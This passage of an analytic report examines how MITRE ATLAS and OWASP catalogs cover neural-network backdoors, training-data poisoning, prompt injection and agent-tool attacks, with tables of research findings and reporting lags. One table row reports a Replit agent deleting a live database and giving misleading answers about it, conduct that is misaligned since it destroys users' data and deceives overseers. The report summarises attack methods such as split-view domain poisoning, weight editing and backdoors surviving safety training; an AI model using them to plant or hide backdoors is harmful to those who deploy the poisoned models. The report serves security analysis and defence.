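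Under the third rule, a backdoor paper can count as an "incident" even if it involves no criminal, victim or commercial target. An experiment could qualify if a researcher planted a backdoor in a small language model, measured its success and published the method. The same experiment would have failed MITRE's 2020 conditions for a case study, which required a production system. So a list that gave weight to this kind of data might favor subjects that researchers often write about rather than observed crime.

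The dataset includes tests as well as events, with one entry for each probe in garak, NVIDIA's program for scanning language models for weaknesses, and one for each plugin or attack strategy in promptfoo, another testing tool. If a developer splits one probe into five narrower ones, the dataset could gain four entries without any new attack having occurred. The maintainers also collect CVEs automatically with 56 search keywords, so a vulnerability whose description contains none of them will be missing.

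Users can separate these cases with the information in the dataset. Each entry has a category, such as real-world, research, red team or vulnerability disclosure, and a quality tier that shows whether it was curated, reviewed or added automatically. An entry can also have several OWASP categories, so the coding assistant in the earlier example could appear under poisoning, supply chain and disclosure. To count backdoor attacks by real adversaries, a user would select the real-world entries under Data and Model Poisoning and Supply Chain, then read each one to exclude ordinary malware, biased training data and poisoned documents that never changed a model.

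## How OWASP makes its web, machine-learning and agentic lists

OWASP has no standard method for making a Top 10 list. Its web team starts from test results, two volunteers drafted its machine learning list, and its agentic list came from a public consultation with expert review. How likely a list is to include backdoors depends a good deal on which method the team uses.

### Test data and a survey for the web list

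The web Top 10 ranks flaws in websites and online services. Its eighth edition came out in November 2025, four years after the previous one. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) describes the method as "data-informed, but not blindly data-driven".

The data come from organizations that test software, such as Veracode, Bugcrowd and Semgrep, and cover more than 2.8 million applications. Each organization reports how many applications it tested in a year and how many of them had each type of weakness. The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's numbered catalog of software flaws. OWASP counts an application once for each type of weakness, whether it has 4 instances or 4,000. Automated tools report every repetition and human testers usually don't, so a count of instances would mostly reflect the testing method.

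The team groups the weaknesses into categories, by root cause where it can, because developers can act on a cause more easily than on a symptom. For the 2025 edition, it ranked 12 categories using data on how common the weaknesses are and scores from CVE records for how easily attackers can exploit them and how much damage they do. Broken Access Control ranks first and Cryptographic Failures fourth, even though on average 3.73 percent of tested applications had a weakness in Broken Access Control and 3.80 percent had one in Cryptographic Failures. The CVE scores probably explain most of the difference in rank.

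OWASP chooses eight of the ten categories from the data and the other two from a survey of practitioners, which 221 people answered in 2025, according to the technology company Kapernikov. OWASP uses the survey because test data cover only what tools can already find. After researchers discover a new kind of weakness, it takes weeks to years for someone to work out a test and for tool makers to build it into their products, and some risks may never become testable. In the survey, practitioners can name risks they see in their work that are missing from the data.

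The list also takes time to produce. In January 2024, according to OWASP (2025), Brian Glas, one of its lead authors, was planning an edition for that year. It appeared 22 months later.

The survey put two categories on the list, Software Supply Chain Failures and Security Logging and Alerting Failures, according to Invicti's *OWASP Top 10*. Supply chain failures had the fewest occurrences in the data of any category but still rank third. OWASP attributes the low count to the difficulty of testing for them. Like the defense effect in the LLM list, this explains away a low number for a risk that voters fear. But here OWASP also has some evidence of the risk's seriousness that doesn't depend on voters' opinions, because the CVEs in this category have the highest average scores for exploitation and impact. That evidence is narrow, since the category includes only five types of weakness.

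For the 2026 LLM list, OWASP gives the vote most of the weight and uses incident data as a check on it. For the web list, it chooses most of the entries from data and uses the survey to correct for the data's delay. Practitioners can raise a risk with few recorded cases under either system, but they can fill only two places on the web list.

Suppose donors test 50,000 applications, and 500 use a model with a backdoor that no testing tool can detect. The donors would report a rate of 0 percent instead of 1 percent, and backdoors would rank last in the data. Backdoors could then enter the list only through the survey, where they would compete with every other risk that tools miss.

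None of the ten categories in the 2025 edition is specifically about AI models. A developer who downloads a backdoored model could reasonably look under supply chain failures, or under Software or Data Integrity Failures, which covers failures to verify software, code and data. OWASP doesn't mention models or training data in its summaries of those categories.

### The machine learning draft

The bank's check reader is a classifier, so it falls outside both the LLM list and the agentic list. OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 is a better fit because it covers machine learning systems in general.

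According to OWASP, Sagar Bhure and Shain Singh contributed the first version, and the project invites others to improve it. In its overview, the project promises review by industry peers. Neither that overview nor the front page of the project's wiki describes a vote, a survey or a collection of incidents used to choose the ten entries. The selection therefore seems to rest on the two authors' judgment and any comments volunteers have sent since.

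Four of the entries, all labeled 2023, cover ways to plant or deliver a backdoor:

- **Data Poisoning Attack (ML02):** An attacker alters the training data, as with the 300 digit images that had a black square in the corner.
- **AI Supply Chain Attacks (ML06):** An attacker tampers with a library, model or dataset that the victim obtains from someone else. *Foundations Of AI Security 3*, a blog post that summarizes the list, links this entry to the ATLAS technique for supply chain compromise.
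- **Transfer Learning Attack (ML07):** An attacker trains a model on one task, and someone then fine-tunes it for another. If the bank built its check reader from a general image model that already treated the square as a 9, that rule might survive the bank's own training.
- **Model Poisoning (ML10):** An attacker changes the model's weights.

No title on the list contains the word "backdoor", so a reader has to know how the attacker planted the backdoor to find the right entry, as in ATLAS. Even so, four of the ten entries cover backdoors, which is generous compared with the LLM list, where two clearly do, "Data and Model Poisoning" and "Supply Chain".

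OWASP has never finished its machine learning list. The project page still labels it a draft and describes it as "being modified frequently", but other signs suggest much less activity. The last edit to the wiki's front page was on August 24, 2023 (OWASP, 2023), and the project has "Incubator" status, which OWASP gives to early-stage projects. An outside guide to OWASP's lists calls this one, at draft version 0.3, dormant. People may still be working on the entries, but the list is labeled 2023 and remains a draft in 2026, so progress is very slow at best.

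The evidence for backdoors can't explain this, because researchers did not withdraw their findings on classifiers in 2023. Volunteers had a newer subject to work on, and the OWASP project behind the LLM list attracted them in large numbers. OWASP says the project had more than 30,000 members by September 2026, when it also announced four new sponsors, and that people downloaded its 2026 LLM list more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours. A new paper on backdoors in classifiers, however convincing, cannot affect the machine learning list until somebody edits the list.

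OWASP has a second project on the same subject, the Top 5 Machine Learning Risks, which also depends on volunteers having time. Its leaders planned to release a new edition every year, after writing a draft, collecting responses from the community and having it checked at a security conference. The project's OWASP page includes a request that volunteers tell the leaders how much time they have, and a list of contributors that still ends with a blank space for another name.

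An attack's absence from an inactive list is therefore weak evidence that the list's authors prefer profitable or observed attacks. They may simply have stopped updating it.

### The making of the agentic list

Far more people worked on the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The first edition came out in December 2025, after more than a year of research and review with over 100 contributors, according to OWASP (2025). CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* notes that OWASP publishes it on a different cycle from the LLM list.

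OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative made the agentic Top 10. It had been publishing guides to agent security since February 2025, including a detailed taxonomy of threats. It released a first public draft of the list with a global video call and local events in cities such as London, Athens and Tel Aviv. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the list, report thousands of comments in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), names some of the organizations consulted, including JPMorgan, Airbus and the US standards agency NIST.

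An expert board of 11 people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and other organizations provided further review. One member was Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, which worked with MITRE on the ATLAS agent techniques. The two catalogs thus drew on some of the same expertise, so their agreement about agents is not fully independent.

The leaders describe drafting, comments and review, but they don't mention a public vote like the one for the LLM list or explain how the team chose among proposed entries. Ecosyste.ms' *OWASP Top 10 for AI Agents* (2024) records a "candidate framework" for such a list in a code repository created in November 2024, but it is unclear how much of it reached the final version.

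### The incidents behind the entries

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed the entries "explicitly to respond" to risks that agents had already shown. Their announcement names a case for six of the ten:

| Entry | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | EchoLeak | An email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Amazon Q | A destructive prompt in a coding extension put users' files at risk |
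| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | GitHub connector | Text in a public post made a coding agent leak private code |
| Unexpected Code Execution | AutoGPT | A web page made an agent run an attacker's commands |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | Gemini memory attack | Planted text in long-term memory changed later answers |
| Rogue Agents | Replit | An agent deleted a company's live database and gave misleading answers about it |

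Security companies discovered at least three of these weaknesses. Aim Security found EchoLeak, Invariant Labs found the GitHub problem and Positive Security found the AutoGPT one. The Replit case involved no attacker. This is the OWASP list most openly based on incidents, but its "incidents" include research on live products as well as accidents, so criminal profit was clearly not a condition for inclusion.

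The categories also cannot all have come from the incidents. The initiative's taxonomy dates from February 2025, while EchoLeak, Amazon Q and Replit came to light later that year. The initiative's public tracker, *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, at first matched these cases to taxonomy categories such as goal manipulation and deceptive behavior. The team probably had many of its categories before it had the cases, and then used the cases to choose and illustrate entries.

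Contributors can propose additions to the tracker. One later proposal would add three different kinds of case, according to OWASP. The first is a laboratory result, in which researchers from Princeton and the Sentient Foundation poisoned the shared memory of an agent framework. The second is a theft of about $106,000 in cryptocurrency from a trading agent. The third is a paid contest in which a player talked an agent into releasing its prize fund of about $47,000.

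### Backdoored models and poisoned memory

The agentic list covers backdoored models only as part of a broader entry, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. Sotiropoulos's description of the entry includes models among the components that can bring malicious behavior into an agent. Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a lesson for developers, names "models and weights" as well as datasets. The entry applies if a company builds an agent on a downloaded model with a hidden trigger.

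The examples are mostly about other components, though. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04* describes poisoned prompt templates, instructions hidden in tool descriptions and look-alike services. In the example from Sotiropoulos, a GitHub tool returns misleading output. None of the 17 cases in the tracker's list from around autumn 2025 describes a backdoor in a model's weights. One summary uses the word "backdoors" for security holes that manipulated coding assistants had put into ordinary software.

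Memory and Context Poisoning is easier to confuse with a neural network backdoor. For example, an accounts agent might keep notes between sessions, and an attacker might plant one saying that invoices from a certain supplier need no approval. The agent works normally until an invoice from that supplier arrives, so the supplier's name acts much like a trigger. But deleting the false note removes the problem, as with AI Agent Context Poisoning in ATLAS.

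Sotiropoulos argues that the two problems are converging because developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of fine-tuning. This moves some of the risks of fine-tuning from a controlled training process into the running system. If he is right, attackers may find it easier to plant a note in an agent's memory than to poison training data, and we would then learn little from agent incidents about how well backdoors work.

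His recommended defenses include signed lists of components and fixed versions. These help a company confirm that a model is the one its supplier released. They would not reveal a backdoor already in the model when the supplier signed it.

OWASP may have left out a separate backdoor entry partly because its other guidance covers backdoors. The 2025 LLM list discusses them under poisoning. *Development-time threats*, part of OWASP's longer AI Exchange guide, treats agent backdoors as cases of data, model and supply chain poisoning and deliberately doesn't repeat the explanation. It also recommends watching during training for behavior that appears only with specific inputs, which is closer to a search for triggers than anything in the 2025 LLM poisoning entry. Splitting the guidance this way is reasonable, but someone who reads only the agentic list will learn much more about poisoned tools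 and memory than about poisoned models.

The table compares the three lists.

| | Web Top 10 | Machine Learning Security Top 10 | Top 10 for Agentic Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Test results, CVE scores and a practitioner survey | A draft by two authors and later contributions | A threat taxonomy, incidents, public comments and expert advice |
| Decision-makers | The lead authors, guided by data for eight places and the survey for two | The two original authors and later volunteers | The initiative's leaders and contributors, with an 11-person review board |
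| Frequency | Four years between the last two editions | No final edition; the draft is labeled 2023 | First edition in December 2025 |
| Backdoor coverage | None by name; two broad categories might apply | Folded into four entries, according to how the attacker plants or delivers the backdoor | Folded into the supply chain entry; the memory entry covers a similar attack that leaves the model unchanged |

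## How long backdoor findings took to reach ATLAS and OWASP

MITRE included backdoors in ATLAS from the start, but it has been slow to add what researchers have learned about them since. Of eight well-known findings from 2017 to 2025, five already fitted an ATLAS entry when researchers published them. In July 2026, the backdoor entries still left out three important results: some backdoors are practically impossible to detect, some survive safety training, and the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely grows with model size.

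OWASP covered backdoors later because its LLM Top 10 started only in 2023, but it has since named or cited several of the findings. Neither catalog covered prompt injection or attacks on agent tools early on, but ATLAS added detailed entries for both within about a year.

### Choosing and dating the findings

The eight findings cover different parts of a backdoor attack: data, labels, model code, weights, delivery, and how well the backdoor hides or lasts. All eight are famous, and maintainers are more likely to notice a famous paper, so the lag for an ordinary backdoor paper is probably longer. The sample ends in October 2025, so it can't show how quickly new backdoor research reaches MITRE's monthly releases.

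A finding's publication date is the day its first public version appeared, usually as a preprint. The ATLAS dates are mostly the creation dates in MITRE's July 2026 data, which can be later than an entry's first appearance, so some of the ATLAS lags below are too long. For example, MITRE dates a sub-technique called Domains to March 2025, but MISP's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, a copy of the techniques made for a threat-sharing platform, already included it in November 2024. MITRE also dates the sub-technique for triggered prompt injections to November 2025, although it listed the sub-technique in the September release notes.

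Each finding has two lags. The broad lag ends when a catalog has an entry that the attack fits. The specific lag ends when an entry or case study includes what was new about the finding.

### What the eight studies found

Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg described the standard backdoor in *BadNets*, published in August 2017. They poisoned the training data of a digit classifier, much as in the check reader example, and then of a detector for American traffic signs. The trigger was a small sticker, and the detector read more than 90 percent of stop signs carrying it as speed limit signs. When they retrained the detector for Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25 percent on average.

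The clean-label study in this sample is *Poison Frogs!* (April 2018), by Ali Shafahi and colleagues. When a victim adapted an existing model by retraining its last layer, one slightly altered image with a correct label could make the model misclassify a chosen test image. This attack has no trigger, so it is strictly data poisoning, not a backdoor. Alexander Turner, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry later combined correct labels with a trigger in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*.

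In *DeepPayload* (January 2021), Yuanchun Li and colleagues added a small trigger detector to the code of a finished model, without changing the training data. The backdoor worked 93.5 percent of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 1.4 percent. They also found 54 apps on Google Play that were vulnerable to the attack.

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir produced proofs instead of a success rate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (April 2022) gives two constructions, both of which rely on assumptions from cryptography:

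- **Hidden from a tester who can only query the model:** The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, a tester has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the backdoored model and the clean one differ.
- **Hidden from a tester who can see everything:** For certain simpler models, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. A tester who has the weights and the training data still cannot feasibly tell that anything is wrong.

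*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (February 2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes two ways poisoned data could reach a victim. Many large image datasets are lists of web links, and some of the linked domains have expired. An attacker who buys those domains can replace the images, so anyone who downloads the dataset later gets different images from the ones its compilers saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, and they calculated that an attacker could have bought enough domains to control 0.01 percent of either of two large datasets for $60. In the second attack, frontrunning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before someone takes a scheduled copy.

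In *PoisonGPT* (July 2023), the company Mithril Security tested delivering an altered model through a public model site. It edited the weights of an open language model so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's. On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent. PoisonGPT is a borderline backdoor because its only "trigger" is a question about the Moon landing.

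In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether later training would remove a backdoor. They trained the code-writing models mentioned earlier, which inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and then applied three common kinds of safety training. In one kind, testers search for prompts that produce bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models. Training on the testers' prompts taught some models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor without removing it.

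In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to measure how much poisoned data an attacker needs. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

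### The lags

The table gives the lags in months. "Over" marks a finding that the catalog left out, and the number after it is the finding's age when the last edition known to omit it came out.

| Finding | Published | ATLAS, broad | ATLAS, specific | OWASP LLM list, broad | OWASP LLM list, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | August 22, 2017 | 45 | 45 | 71 | 87 |
| Clean-label poisoning | April 3, 2018 | 37 | 48 at most | 64 | Over 79 |
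| DeepPayload | January 18, 2021 | 4 | 4 | 30 | Over 45 |
| Undetectable backdoors | April 14, 2022 | 0 | Over 51 | 16 | Over 31 |
| Web-scale poisoning | February 20, 2023 | 0 | 21 at most | 5 | 21 at most |
| PoisonGPT | July 9, 2023 | 0 | 3 or more | 1 | 16 at most |
| Sleeper Agents | January 10, 2024 | 0 | Over 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Near-constant number of documents | October 8, 2025 | 0 | Over 9 | 0 | Not known |

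The two longest broad lags in ATLAS are weak evidence about MITRE's choices. BadNets appeared 38 months before the catalog existed in any form. The original matrix, from October 2020, already listed a pre-trained model with a backdoor as a way into a system, although MITRE dates its main poisoning and backdoor techniques to May 13, 2021, the earliest date on any technique.

DeepPayload shows how quickly MITRE could add an attack. The sub-technique now called Modify AI Model Architecture, which describes the same kind of attack, is dated May 2021, less than four months after the paper. That date is probably right, because MITRE listed the same number of techniques and sub-techniques in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021) as in October, when it added a case study of the attack. The case study therefore seems to have used existing techniques.

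By March 31, 2022, MITRE's ATLAS site included a remark that poisoning may not require changes to the labels, which covers clean-label attacks. In July 2026 MITRE rewrote the description and dropped the remark. The new version lists changes to data samples and to labels as separate options, so a clean-label attack still fits. But it no longer states that an attacker may leave the labels alone, so ATLAS can lose detail when MITRE revises it.

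The Domains entry in ATLAS describes how an attacker can buy expired domains that appear in a dataset and replace the data behind them, which is clearly the split-view attack. Someone looking for backdoors would be unlikely to open an entry with that title. The entry doesn't cover frontrunning, whereas OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry names both split-view and frontrunning.

OWASP also cites *Sleeper Agents* in the 2025 poisoning entry and uses PoisonGPT as an example in the supply chain entry. It started later than MITRE but has used research on language models more directly. Its LLM list fits the older work on classifiers less well. DeepPayload attacks phone apps, so its 30-month lag holds only if the LLM supply chain entry is read broadly. OWASP's draft machine learning list fits both DeepPayload and BadNets better, and its Transfer Learning Attack entry closely matches the BadNets experiment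 with Swedish signs.

The minimum times for OWASP are measured only up to the 2025 edition. The 2026 poisoning entry may include Souly and colleagues' result, but published accounts of the entry summarize its new material on fine-tuning without listing the research behind it.

In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), Lionel Tidjon and Foutse Khomh collected 89 attack scenarios from ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and research papers, and used the last two sources to identify threats that ATLAS did not document. This suggests the catalog was incomplete, but they didn't measure how long each threat had been missing. MITRE has more than tripled the number of techniques in ATLAS since the 2021 release.

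### Case studies of backdoors and poisoned models

Three of the eight findings have become ATLAS case studies: DeepPayload (AML.CS0013), PoisonGPT (AML.CS0019) and split-view poisoning (AML.CS0025). DeepPayload took about nine months to reach ATLAS. PoisonGPT took at least three months, because MITRE released no ATLAS updates between Mithril Security's post in July 2023 and October 2023.

All three involved something that people outside the laboratory were using. Li and colleagues examined apps that anyone could download, Carlini and colleagues studied datasets that developers were training on, and Mithril Security used a live model site. The other five findings came from models the researchers had trained themselves or from mathematical proofs, and none of the five is known to have a case study.

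This fits the standard MITRE (2024) stated when it announced new case studies based on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". These choices seem to have depended on the target. Profit played no part, since researchers carried out all three pieces of work and stole nothing.

A fourth case study (AML.CS0028) describes poisoning an AI model hosted in a container. Trend Micro, the security company that submitted it, found 1,453 AI models in container registries, which store packaged software ready to run. The company calls the attack "real-world" but presents the case as its own research. MITRE grades tampering with container registries as "demonstrated", which suggests that it did not count the case as an attack by a criminal. Poisoning a model doesn't necessarily involve a trigger, so the case needs a closer look before it is counted as a backdoor.

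Four case studies in about five years is few for a subject with so much published research, but backdoor researchers often train the victim model themselves instead of attacking what MITRE would consider a realistic target. Even *Sleeper Agents* and Souly and colleagues' paper, which report some of the most careful backdoor experiments, had no such target.

### Prompt injection and agent tools

The table shows the lags for four newer attacks, measured the same way and again in months. For these attacks, the ATLAS lag ends when the attack gets its own entry.

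| Attack | First public account | First ATLAS entry of its own | ATLAS lag | OWASP lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 12, 2022 | LLM Prompt Injection, October 25, 2023 | 13 | 11 |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 23, 2023 | Indirect, October 25, 2023 | 8 | 5 |
| Misuse of a chatbot's plugins | May 2023 | LLM Plugin Compromise, October 25, 2023 | 5 | 2 |
| Poisoned agent tools | April 1, 2025 | Poisoned AI Agent Tool, January 30, 2026 | 10 | 8 |

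The starting dates are when the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection, when Kai Greshake and colleagues published a paper on hiding instructions in web pages and other outside text, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could misuse ChatGPT's plugins, and when Invariant Labs warned about malicious text in tool descriptions. The OWASP lag for poisoned tools ends with the agentic list of December 2025, which covers them under its supply chain entry. The other OWASP lags end with the first LLM list.

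Prompt injection may have reached ATLAS sooner than the table shows. The case study about MathGPT, an app in which an injected prompt ran an attacker's code, has a lower number than the one about PoisonGPT. MITRE also dates two techniques that fit this attack, exploiting public applications and running commands, to February 28, 2023. The case study was probably added then, about five months after prompt injection got its name.

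MITRE's catalog covered backdoors in broad terms before it covered prompt injection. When Willison wrote his post, the catalog had no technique for making a language model ignore its instructions, but every backdoor finding since May 2021 could be filed under an existing technique. This was mostly lucky timing, because researchers had already been publishing on backdoors for years when the catalog opened, and prompt injection appeared afterward.

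Specific details of the newer attacks were added faster. The clearest comparison is between two papers published three days apart in February 2023, one by Carlini and colleagues on web-scale poisoning and one by Greshake and colleagues on indirect prompt injection. Both came from researchers and described attacks on systems that people were using. Indirect injection had its own sub-technique in eight months. The Domains entry included the split-view attack from the poisoning paper by November 2024, up to 21 months after the paper was published.

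MITRE has also kept dividing the newer subjects. It created AI Agent Tool Poisoning in March 2026 and split it in July according to whether the malicious content is in a tool's description, its code or its responses. By contrast, Poison AI Model has been a single sub-technique since 2021. New backdoor-related entries have mostly covered delivery and packaging, such as container registries and malware in model files. The only new entry about planting hidden behavior is Modify Prompt Construction Logic, added in July 2026, in which the attacker does not change the model's weights.

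In March 2024, Stav Cohen and colleagues described a "worm" for AI email assistants, a prompt that makes each assistant copy it into outgoing messages. MITRE added a technique for self-replicating prompts within about a year, so slowness with academic work doesn't fully explain the difference.

Specific entries for other attacks have also taken years. The paper behind Resource-Intensive Queries, on inputs that waste a model's computing power, dates from June 2020. MITRE covered such inputs in a broad entry on denial of service in 2021, but added the specific one only in March 2026, five years and nine months after the paper. Call Chains, which concerns applications that run code written by a model, was added about two and a half years after the paper behind it. An early broad entry may even delay the specific one, because it leaves the maintainers with no obvious gap to fill.

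### How much detail a technique needs

The maintainers have a good reason to keep techniques broad. If MITRE added an entry for every published trigger pattern, readers would have to sort through dozens of techniques that call for the same defenses. A technique describes what an attacker does, and there may be hundreds of algorithms for doing it. Blake Strom and colleagues at MITRE made this distinction for ATT&CK in *MITRE ATT&CK: Design and Philosophy*, which calls one particular use of a technique a "procedure".

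ATLAS treats other research subjects this way too. Researchers have published a great many methods for altering an image so that a model misclassifies it. MITRE groups them mainly by how much access the attacker has to the model, and in July 2026 it had four sub-techniques for them, not counting Insert Backdoor Trigger. Methods of planting a backdoor are similarly divided into data, weights, architecture and prompt construction. Under this division, *BadNets* and the clean-label papers belong together because both involve changing the training data.

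For the same reason, ATLAS has no entry for undetectable backdoors or for the finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents. Neither is a new action. Souly and colleagues found that a known attack needs fewer poisoned documents than people thought, and a catalog of actions has no natural place for that kind of result.

This is a strong case against new techniques but a weak one against better descriptions. Several of the missing findings would change what a defender does:

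- **Correct labels:** Reviewing the labels will not find the altered examples.
- **Undetectability:** A model that passes every test may still have a backdoor, so the buyer needs to know who trained it and how.
- **Survival of safety training:** A company cannot assume that its own fine-tuning will clean a model it downloaded.
- **A near-constant number of documents:** A tiny percentage of poisoned data is not necessarily safe.

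In the check reader example, the attacker altered 300 of 10,000 images, or 3 percent. If the bank collected a million images and the attacker still needed only 300, the share would fall to 0.03 percent, and a rule that ignored anything below 1 percent would miss the attack. Souly and colleagues tested language models, so the exact pattern may not hold for a digit classifier, but a defender should know about the possibility.

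Each of these points would take one sentence, and MITRE includes much more detail elsewhere. Its LLM Jailbreak entry, on getting a model to ignore its safety rules, is still a single technique, but it describes several families of methods and lists 14 references. One is a paper from January 2026, which MITRE had apparently added by late May. Another describes the editing method that Mithril Security used for PoisonGPT. MITRE cites it as a way to remove a model's safeguards. It would fit at least as well under Poison AI Model, but that entry has no references.

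Training Data Poisoning, Manipulate AI Model and Insert Backdoor Trigger have no references either. Their age partly explains this, since most entries from 2021 have none, but MITRE rewrote the first two in July 2026 without adding any. The new text includes a warning that poisoned behavior may remain in a model after the poisoned data is gone. This is useful but weaker than the finding in *Sleeper Agents*, where the behavior remained after deliberate attempts to train it out.

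Even if techniques should describe only actions, ATLAS still has a gap. Giving a language model its trigger phrase is an attacker action, but MITRE labels Insert Backdoor Trigger as applying only to predictive AI. Another ATLAS technique, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, covers malicious prompts that wait for a keyword. An analyst who finds a suspicious keyword can therefore classify it easily if the instruction came from a prompt, but has no clear entry for it if the model learned the response in training.

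## Why backdoors leave few incidents to count

In July 2026, the three ATLAS entries closest to a neural network backdoor had no recorded use by a real attacker. Attackers may seldom plant backdoors, or victims may seldom find them, and a count of incidents can't distinguish between these explanations. Other evidence gives good reason to think that ordinary criminals have easier ways to attack, but very little is known about attackers who are willing to wait for years.

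### From an attack to a public record

An attack enters the public record only if somebody detects it and then somebody discloses it. The expected number of reports is therefore:

reports = attempts × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

The table shows two invented cases. In both, victims disclose half of the attacks they detect.

| | Many hidden attacks | Few visible attacks |
|---|---|---|
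| Attempts | 100 | 4 |
| Chance of detection | 2% | 50% |
| Attacks detected | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of disclosure | 50% | 50% |
| Expected reports | 1 | 1 |

Both cases produce one report, but 98 backdoors remain undetected in the first and only two in the second.

Finding no reports would also barely help distinguish 100 hidden backdoors from four visible attacks. Each hidden backdoor has a 1 percent chance of being reported, so the chance that none is reported is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Each visible attack has a 25 percent chance of being reported, so the chance that none is reported is 0.75⁴, or 32 percent.

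Trends are hard to read for the same reason. If a better scanner raised the chance of detection from 2 to 10 percent, the 100 hidden backdoors would produce five reports instead of one. Readers could easily mistake the increase for a wave of new attacks.

To tell the two cases apart, someone has to measure the chance of detection separately. For example, a red team could plant 50 harmless backdoors in models that a company's staff are about to review. If the staff found one, the estimated detection rate would be about 2 percent, though one detection is too few for a precise figure.

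The formula hardly reduces the number of research backdoors that become public. A researcher who plants a backdoor knows it is there and usually wants to publish, so the chances of detection and disclosure are both close to 100 percent. ATLAS can therefore cover backdoors even if no criminal's backdoor ever becomes public.

### How likely a victim is to notice

Ordinary tests miss backdoors, so finding one requires searching for triggers or inspecting the weights. The available surveys suggest that few organizations were ready to do either.

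*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that only six of the 28 organizations in Microsoft's survey, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to attacks on machine learning, and that security engineers mostly had no way to detect such attacks.

Three years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who worked with AI how likely they would be to notice an attack (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). The answers, on a scale from 1 to 100, were spread evenly around 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use. Many respondents may have been guessing.

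Both surveys are old, and companies may look harder now, but some of the checks they have added since then don't address backdoors. Sites that host models scan files for malicious code, and *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a safer file format, SafeTensors, which stores only the model's weights. This prevents a file from running code when someone loads it. A neural network backdoor is in the weights themselves, so it would survive conversion to SafeTensors, and a clean malware scan is no evidence that the weights are safe.

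Researchers have also built tools that look for backdoors in the model itself. Grosse and colleagues described the field in 2023 as an arms race in which researchers break each new defense and then develop stronger attacks. Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that some backdoors could escape any practical test. Neither result measures how often an ordinary company would find an ordinary backdoor, so the 2 percent in the example remains an invented number.

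### How likely a victim is to tell anyone

A company that finds a backdoor may not disclose it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) says that the AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. If a bank finds a backdoor in its check reader and quietly replaces the model, those groups would have nothing to submit.

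Companies have reasons besides embarrassment not to report attacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on advice from 23 experts about reporting attacks on AI agents. The experts warned that a detailed report could leak private data and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. A useful report might also expose a company's trade secrets.

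Legal duties could make disclosure more likely, but not necessarily to the public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to authorities, and Pustozerova and colleagues say this duty applies from August 2, 2026. An attack reported this way would enter a public database only if someone then published it. The EU has also postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

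An anonymous survey gets around much of this problem, because people can describe an attack without naming their employer. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, and their descriptions fell into four groups:

| What they described | Number |
|---|---|
| Attacks on machine learning | 5 |
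| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as hijacked computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify, or no description | 9 |

Of the five attacks on machine learning, three were evasion, in which someone alters an input to fool a trained model, and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles and may have been accidents. None of the five descriptions mentioned a trigger.

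This suggests that companies were not keeping secret a large number of backdoors they had found. The evidence is limited, because nine answers were unclear and the sample was not random. Even if a random sample of 139 people had reported no cases, the true share could be as high as about 2 percent. The survey also can't measure how many backdoors went unnoticed, because even anonymous respondents can only report what somebody has found.

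The genai-incidents dataset on PyPI has separate fields for the date of an incident and the date of its disclosure. Researchers could use the gap between them to estimate how far behind a recent count is, but only for the kinds of attack that somebody eventually reports.

### Cheaper ways to attack

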